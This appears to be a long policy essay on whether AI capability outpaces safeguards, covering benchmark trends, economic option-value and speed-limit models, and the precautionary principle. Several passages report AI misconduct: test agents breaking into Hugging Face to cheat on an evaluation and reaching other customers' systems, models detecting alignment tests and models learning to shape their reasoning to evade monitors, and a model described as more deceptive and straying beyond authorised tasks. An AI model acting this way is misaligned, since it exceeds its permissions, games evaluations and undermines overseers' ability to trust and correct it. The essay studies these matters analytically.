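In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. A backlog of improvements can run out, so a few months of rapid change don't establish a lasting trend.

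*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So the loss figures missed much of the progress before 2026, and a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that models are gaining abilities seven times as fast.

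### Faster progress on tests of ability

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight curves to early test scores, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and checking how well each predicted the next six months of results. It then added another result and repeated the test. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

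The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and progress on it didn't accelerate. Epoch AI had only about a year of data on older models for that test, so it could have missed a change.

One of the three measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR estimated a time horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the uncertainty range for the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the GPT-5 figure were exact, the time horizon could have been doubling anywhere from every six weeks to every eight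 months.

Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limits of its ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This is modest evidence for restricting AI because of its pace, since evaluators who can't find a model's limits can't say which safeguards it needs.

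Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass one popular test's automatic checks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter real tasks than forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The acceleration may therefore be smaller outside tests, though Naam's data still show AI improving.

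### Whether AI is causing the acceleration

METR investigated Anthropic from the inside in 2026 and estimated that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, progress without the extra help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

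The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused the speedup. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's also roughly doubled once, in late 2025, and the company may simply have been later to benefit from this kind of training.

If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve, whereas if a new training method caused a one-time increase in the rate of progress, it should continue at the new rate. Another year of results from both companies would help show which explanation is right. This matters because recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect a gap between capability and control to keep widening.

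### How well developers control their models

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. METR reviewed the claim in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

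If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, making it more capable removes the protection. This is the strongest evidence about safeguards for the argument from pace. But it is one evaluator's judgement of one company at one time, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards are improving or how fast. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a claim of very low risk, but that claim concerned automated research rather than misalignment, so the two reviews don't show a trend.

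Some safeguards become less effective as models improve, even if nobody neglects them. In a November study listed among METR's notes, researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like bait. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only during the test.

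Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before acting. METR gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about how to write that reasoning, and their average success at controlling it on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A model with enough control could leave a harmful plan out of its written reasoning, but 8.8% is still low. In August 2025, METR researchers found that models from three companies struggled to evade such monitoring, though those models are now more than a year old.

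### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models broke in to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents but the people on call let the evaluation continue. The agents also got into systems belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI says its security team noticed the activity behind the break-in, but by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had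 already detected and stopped the intruders on Hugging Face's systems.

The alarm worked in June, but people misjudged what it meant, and more alarms alone wouldn't fix that. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a weekend of activity. At one minute per event, a person would need about seven working weeks to read them. Hugging Face used AI models for this work, which suggests that human reading speed needn't limit supervision if people can trust the AI that reads for them.

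OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on purpose for the test, so the incident isn't evidence of how often agents escape in ordinary use. A single incident also can't show whether supervision is getting better or worse.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its decision to give up the October release in a competitive market is good evidence against the claim that competition makes companies ignore every warning.

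It is less informative about models that companies use internally. According to OpenAI's later account, the Hugging Face incident came from a research model that the company never intended to release, so a required pre-release check wouldn't have stopped it.

### Software flaws found and fixed

AI helps people find software flaws, which attackers can exploit until someone fixes them. By mid-November 2026, the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the rise to AI, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

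VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total were fixed.

Both sides of this comparison count flaws, so they can be compared directly. But we can't tell from a single count whether the backlog is growing or fixes just take time. If maintainers take three months to fix a flaw and most reports are less than three months old, nearly all of them will still be open even if the maintainers are keeping up perfectly. Monthly figures for reports and fixes would show which is happening. Well-resourced companies can also fix flaws quickly. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more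 than in any earlier full year.

The 4,866 flaws existed before anyone reported them, and AI makes such flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. The danger depends on whether defenders fix each flaw before attackers find it.

### Institutions and adaptation lag

The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first group was originally due in August 2026, so its delay is sixteen months. In Lee's account, Claude Opus 4.6 overtook GPT-5.2 as the leading model on METR's chart after only two months. If that were typical, the lead would change eight times during a sixteen-month delay.

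Both figures are in months, but the comparison is weak. A new model may add a lot of danger or almost none, and lawmakers chose the postponement, so its length doesn't measure how fast they can work. The postponed duties also mainly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than frontier models in general. The amendment that delayed them also banned apps that make fake nude images. It came into force in July 2026 and the ban began to apply in December, so European institutions could act within months once they had a specific harm to ban.

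Many AI researchers expect institutions to fall behind. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They identified "adaptation lag", the fear that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control it, in 17 interviews. Researchers in 18 interviews worried that automated AI research would amplify every other risk from AI. One said that "it just speeds up other threat models", which is close to the argument from pace.

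The interviews are evidence of what some informed people fear, but they don't measure whether safeguards lag behind AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of them recruited through work on self-improving AI or personal connections, and 14% took part. One author identified the themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted 17. Participants in sixteen interviews also raised doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints such as limited compute.

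Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view expected companies with models that can speed up AI research to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, outsiders will start adapting to a new model well after its developer has begun using it.

### AI that speeds up safety research

AI can also help make AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The productivity of safety research was the main unknown in Gan's model, and these results suggest it could rise quickly for some problems.

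AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have been barely better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

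These studies fit Epoch AI's finding about where progress has accelerated. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can score, and the ten alignment failures were measurable by design. Much capability research is also easy to score, for example by loss or by the number of problems solved, but it isn't easy to score the choice of a promising approach to a poorly understood danger. AI could therefore speed up safety research a great deal and still speed up capability research more. Pachocki similarly thinks AI will contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining at its full potential speed.

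### How fast AI spreads through society

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that rapid progress in laboratories does not mean rapid change outside them, because AI's effects depend on people and organisations adopting it and changing how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. If AI spreads as slowly, institutions will have much longer to adapt than the pace of new models suggests.

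The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use AI at work without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. It also argued that AI companies could automate their own research before the rest of the economy had changed much.

Revenue roughly indicates how fast AI is spreading. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share grows. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with 90% of revenue and one growing 10-fold has the rest, their combined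 revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Even tenfold growth at one company is much faster than the adoption of electricity in factories, though spending on AI doesn't show that organisations have reorganised around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for harms that require wide adoption, such as job losses or institutions that come to depend on AI. It gives little reassurance about agents inside AI companies, since the model behind the Hugging Face incident had no customers.

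### Which measurements can be compared

There is fairly strong evidence that AI capabilities have accelerated, at least in mathematics and programming. The evidence that safeguards and institutions are improving more slowly is mixed, and most of it doesn't measure improvement over time.

| Evidence | Measure of capability | Measure of protection | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss and METR's review | Prediction error | Judgement of safeguards | No common unit |
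| New models and EU duties | Months between models | Months of postponement | Same unit, but a month means different things |
| Anthropic's list of flaws | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed | Yes, but only at one date |
| Hugging Face incident | Time agents take to do damage | Time people take to stop them | Yes, but only in one case |
| Automated alignment research and TASTE | None | Failures reduced, proposals judged | No capability measure to compare |

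Researchers could test whether capability is outrunning control by counting the seriously harmful actions by AI agents that get past supervision in a given period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attempt 100 such actions a month and supervisors stop 99% of them, so one succeeds. A year later, more numerous and capable agents attempt 1,000 a month, and supervisors stop 99.5%. The failure rate has halved, but five harmful actions now succeed each month. Supervisors would have to stop 99.9% to keep the number at one.

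This count measures capability and protection in the same unit. For AI agents, the premise of the argument from pace would be true if the count rose over several generations of models at several companies, and false if it fell while capability kept growing. Researchers would also have to record how much damage each action could do, since one attack on a power grid matters more than a hundred cases of cheating on a test.

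Developers can estimate how many violations go unnoticed by planting known ones and seeing how many their supervisors catch. Outside evaluators with access to companies' internal systems could run the same exercise at each one. The planted violations would have to look real to both the models and the supervisors, which is getting harder as models learn to recognise tests.

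## The value of waiting to learn, and the case for a speed limit

Nobody has yet measured whether AI capability is growing faster than our ability to control it, so governments have to decide now on poor evidence or wait for better evidence. Waiting delays the benefits of better AI. Economists have worked out when such a delay is worthwhile, and their method doesn't require knowing how the harm would happen.

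### Option value

The idea comes from decisions about land. A government that preserves a forest this year can still turn it into farmland next year, but if it clears it now, it can't get the forest back. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the economist Claude Henry showed that this is a reason to leave the forest standing for now if people will soon learn more about what it is worth. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value."

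In the simplest case, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, the option value is:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E stands for an average over everything that might turn out to be true. People who learn the truth before choosing can take the better option in each case, and E averages those outcomes. People who choose without knowing it must take the same option in every case, so the best they can do is the option with the higher average. Learning first never gives a lower average, even if no one dislikes risk.

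Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and nobody can withdraw it once it is out. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 on average.

Suppose people wait for one period, which reduces the value of everything by 10%. If they learn the truth in that time, they go ahead only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble a period later, now worth 1.8. With a chance q of learning the truth, waiting is worth 7.2q + 1.8(1 − q), which is more than the 2 from going ahead immediately if q is above about 4%.

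People can also keep waiting if no answer comes. With a 10% chance of learning the truth each period, waiting until they learn it is worth 3.8, even though that takes ten periods on average.

The example specifies no mechanism of harm, but it still requires a probability of danger, a size of harm and a prospect of learning, and changing any of these can reverse the result. If the chance of danger is below about 3%, going ahead at once is better even if waiting is certain to reveal the truth. The same is true if the chance is 20% but the harm is smaller than 4.

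A rough probability can be enough to decide whether to wait, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use. Someone who puts the danger between 5% and 60% doesn't need to narrow it down, because waiting until the answer is certain is better throughout that range. But a range of 0.01% to 10% is still too wide to tell them whether to wait.

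What people learn must also be able to change what they do. If a company would release its model no matter what the researchers found, waiting is worth only 1.8 in the example, even if the researchers are certain to discover the truth.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, adds that waiting can also have irreversible effects. A government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. Similarly, if governments restrict AI while they wait for better evidence, some people may die of illnesses that better AI would have cured.

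Few researchers have measured option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The same may be true of AI, where people disagree enormously about how much is at stake.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. The more capable the technology is by then, the more damage it does.

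People in this model learn about the risk just by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. The main example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do least harm, and in the others as confidence grows.

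Surprisingly, if the damage would be greater than the benefits, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology makes output grow by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it makes output grow by 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster progress strengthens the case for delay. The irreversible damage a technology can do grows with its capabilities, so a disaster does more harm if progress is fast. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

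This is close to the argument from pace, but it supports a different restriction. In the model, the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so only its use needs to be gradual. Someone could accept the whole analysis and still oppose any limit on training more capable models. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, and those sectors should adopt the technology sooner if it is improving faster.

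The long delays depend heavily on the numbers chosen. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, just above the faster growth rate of 3.8%, and assume that damage in the sectors that can't switch back lasts forever. Damage that starts at 1 a year therefore counts as a total loss of 500, compared with about 70 at the slower growth rate. If people could repair the damage within a few decades, there would be much less reason to wait.

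Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident it is safe. To do that, a regulator has to know roughly which sectors could see the most damage, which is already part of a threat model.

### Learning by using the technology

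Time alone may not reveal much about a technology that nobody uses. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if people discover harms mainly through use, it can be better to adopt AI sooner. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

Suppose the technology in the earlier example brings a gain of 10 or a loss of 30 in each of two periods, and the chance of danger is still 20%. The table shows the best choice in the first period.

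| How people learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt it everywhere | Adopt it in about 70% of the economy |
| By testing it separately, with a certain answer | Adopt it everywhere | Wait |

When people can withdraw the technology, a mistake costs them only one period of damage. It can then be worth adopting a technology that looks like a bad bet, just to find out. If nobody could learn anything, people should refuse this one whenever the chance of danger was above 25%, but if they can learn by using it, the cut-off rises to about 39%. (A sign error in Gans's 2024 draft makes the cut-off too high.)

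Gans thinks separate testing works well for drugs and physical products, but less well when the effects depend on how people behave. A social media algorithm could seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which the regulator either allows an immediate release or requires a limited trial and uses the results to decide whether the product goes on sale.

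This makes things harder for people who want to stop AI development but have no threat model, because researchers have to decide what a test should look for. Someone worried about Amodei's botnet could spend a pause testing whether agents can keep control of hijacked machines. Someone worried only about the pace of progress would have much less idea which tests to run, and would have to rely more on people using AI to find out what harm it does.

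But learning by use is safe only if people can recover from the first serious harm, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for superintelligence. And testing isn't always separate from the real world, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

### How an adaptive speed limit works

If people learn both by using a technology and by waiting, they may want to let it advance a little at a time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that can raise the level of a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, but can never lower it. The company learns about the dangers as the level rises and as time passes.

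Some dangers can be discovered only by using a powerful model for a long time. If a fault appears only after a powerful model has been running for two years, people won't find it by trying the model for a week or by using a weaker one for a decade.

The technology in the model is either good or bad, and the further it goes, the more society gains or loses. The regulator wants whatever is best for society. The company's interests are similar, but it is more willing to gamble, because it keeps a large share of the gains or bears only part of the losses. The company also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell how much more it knows.

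To set an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how far it would advance the technology in each period if it ran the company using only the information it has as regulator. That level becomes the cap. The company can advance more slowly without penalty but can't exceed the cap. The regulator updates the cap as new evidence arrives, so the technology can advance further after good news and may have to stop where it is after bad news.

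Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees society a better worst-case result across every way the company might learn and every degree of willingness to gamble.

The company might have no information beyond what the regulator has, so no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself. The speed limit always does at least that well on average, because the company's private information can only help.

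Suppose a step is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous. The regulator would allow it because it puts the chance of danger at 20%. The company would gain 10 if the step is safe but lose only 20 if it is dangerous, so it goes ahead if it thinks the chance of danger is below a third. Society should want it to go ahead only if the chance is below a quarter. So if the company learns enough to make it hold back, society is better off too.

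If the company privately puts the danger at 30%, it will go ahead even though society would be better off if it stopped. But the regulator doesn't have that information and would also have gone ahead, so the result is no worse than if the regulator had decided. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this reasoning still works when the company waits because it expects to learn more.

Their second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A company that expects the rule to change may act differently from the start, for example by stopping early to get better terms. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace.

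A rule that also paid companies for reaching the cap could offer the same guarantee at first. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payments, so that companies with bad news would stop sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which considered only learning by use, recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments.

These guarantees don't protect society from a regulator who misjudges the danger. The cap depends on the regulator's own estimate, so if that estimate is much too low, the cap will be much too high. The theorems also don't show that anyone should slow AI down, because if the danger is small enough, the best cap might never affect any company.

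Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the 2023 proposal for a pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful models haven't caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. They also think AI may still be some way from needing any policy action. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Rivals, regulators and measurement

The speed-limit model leaves out rivals, but waiting keeps a choice open only if nobody else makes it first. Suppose, in the earlier example, that waiting is certain to reveal whether the technology is safe, but a rival may release it before then. If the rival does, it gets all the benefit if the technology is safe, and everyone suffers the loss of 30 if it is dangerous. Waiting is then worth less than going ahead if the chance of the rival releasing it first is above about 39%.

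The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. An agreement between countries could remove this limit on how long the leader can pause, but each country would need to know what the others were doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race under a shared risk of disaster. In this model, a high enough risk rules out endless racing, but hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace.

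Hidden capabilities are also a problem for a single regulator, who has to know how advanced the technology is to enforce a cap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that outsiders can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. By the time the regulator notices that a company has passed the cap, the irreversible step may already have happened.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also represent the technology's level with a single number, and nobody has a satisfactory one for AI. A cap based on pretraining loss, for example, would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

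Some steps in AI are reversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded. Slow, cautious steps are therefore more valuable for downloadable models, although a company could also lose the ability to withdraw a model on its own servers if the model acted as an agent and copied itself to other computers.

The guarantee also requires a regulator who wants what is best for society. An official who wants to help a favoured company, or who fears blame more than lost benefits, would choose a different cap. A company that knows the cap is too high can go more slowly, but one that knows it is too low has to persuade the regulator to raise it.

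The company's aims also matter. A company might hold back a safe and useful product to protect its existing sales, in which case its caution isn't a sign that society benefits. It might also profit from harm, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The proof doesn't cover such companies because it assumes that whatever is better for society is also better for the company.

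### What to do with the extra time

Amodei says that proposals to slow AI have always faced the question "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all these things, so researchers can study what goes wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

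In terms of option value, Amodei claims that the chance of learning something useful used to be low and is now much higher. The next step also seemed less dangerous in 2023. If the chance of danger in the earlier example were 1% instead of 20%, going ahead would be worth 9.6 and waiting for a definite answer would be worth 8.9. A pause in 2023 could therefore have been a mistake even if researchers had known exactly how to use it.

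But the 2023 letter did ask AI companies and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. That work didn't require models capable of deception, and Amodei's own plan for embedded evaluators resembles it. His reasoning could also justify postponing a slowdown for ever, because next year's models will probably be even more instructive than this year's. At some point, the risk that the next step is irreversible has to outweigh the chance to study a better model.

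According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei names four uses for the time: "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and testing. More reliable procedures and better alignment methods make AI safer directly, so they would be worth having even if nobody learned whether the next model was dangerous. Testing has option value only if a company is prepared to act on a bad result, as OpenAI did when it dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

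Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. Outsiders could judge that promise better if the company said in advance which results would lead it to stop.

A year or two may also be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. Because the US lead over China is much shorter, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, a slowdown limited to the United States would end before researchers had learned enough.

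Anthropic's first step is much smaller. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Under the AI Futures Project's example of a similar rule, companies would have to do their research with models that are nine months old.

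Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, and now thinks 85 would be closer. Braking distance is roughly proportional to the square of speed, so slowing to 50 would cut it by about 70% and slowing to 85 by only 11%. Either could save a driver who sees the edge at the right moment, but a driver who can't see at all has to stop. A 14-day wait gives evaluators time to run many tests on a new model, but not enough time to notice a fault that takes months to appear.

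## Precaution, the burden of proof and the cost of delay

Governments have to decide whether to slow AI development before anyone knows how dangerous the next models will be. If there is never enough evidence to settle the question, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Many people who want restraint think AI companies should have to show that a model is safe, while critics think governments should have to show that it is dangerous. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for decisions like this, and its versions differ on who has the burden.

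### Three versions of the principle

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains the mildest version of the precautionary principle. It bars governments from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government could accept this rule and still do nothing about AI, because the rule only rules out one reason for delay.

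Under a stronger version of the precautionary principle, a threat calls for action even while people are uncertain about it, which goes further than saying that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel quotes the Wingspread Statement, under which people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically".

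The most demanding version of the precautionary principle makes the developer prove safety. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, people who propose a risky activity must show that its benefits outweigh the damage, and they should not proceed if nobody fully understands the possible harm. Many Americans want a similar rule for superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll result does not measure support for applying such a rule to the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

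The Rio and Wingspread texts lower the standard of proof for a suspected harm, but someone must first suspect one. When governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica, but they had a detailed theory of how the chemicals destroy ozone. In the argument from pace, the cause is rapid progress, but the effect is unspecified.

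Developers required to prove safety still need a description of the harm, since they have to know what to test for. Drug companies partly avoid this problem, because a trial records every death and serious illness among the patients, whatever the cause. A limited trial of an AI model could likewise count all the damage the model does, but it would miss any harm that appears only in a more capable model or after years of use.

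The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Judging by METR's October review, Anthropic might pass if a regulator required only that the risk was probably low, but would fail if the regulator required confidence that the risk was low.

### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option in a real dispute, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. A rule against unproven risks therefore forbids every option. In an article for the Cato Institute, he adds that the strong version isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

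Slowing AI carries risks too. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Governments might never dismantle the controls they build to enforce the pause. A rule that forbids any action until it is proved harmless would stop companies from releasing models and governments from imposing a slowdown, since neither can prove that their action is harmless.

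*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle partly because it makes companies research the dangers of their own products. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on AI developers, who have the models and the computers needed to study them. But it answers only part of Sunstein's objection, because if the research is inconclusive, somebody still has to compare the danger of going ahead with the danger of waiting.

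Other defenders of the precautionary principle have tried to save it by ignoring risks with too little evidence. Steel points out that the remedy's own risks may also have enough evidence to count, in which case the principle supports both adopting and rejecting the remedy. Another proposal relies on the idea that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Steel answers that regulating is itself an action, so a government that harms people by regulating also violates the stronger duty.

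### Planning for the worst case

Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note that philosophers increasingly defend a narrower principle for possible catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one in 2006, based on the maximin rule, which says to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. According to Steel, Gardiner would apply it only under four conditions:

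1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to granting that human extinction meets the first condition, since they think nobody can estimate its probability. The second and third conditions are much harder to satisfy together. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives up little but guarantees almost nothing. A lasting worldwide ban might guarantee a great deal, but it would give up most of the benefits of better AI. Gan's plan of doing safety research first falls in between. In the version that gives up the least, the research takes seven and a half months and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years, but some risk of catastrophe remains.

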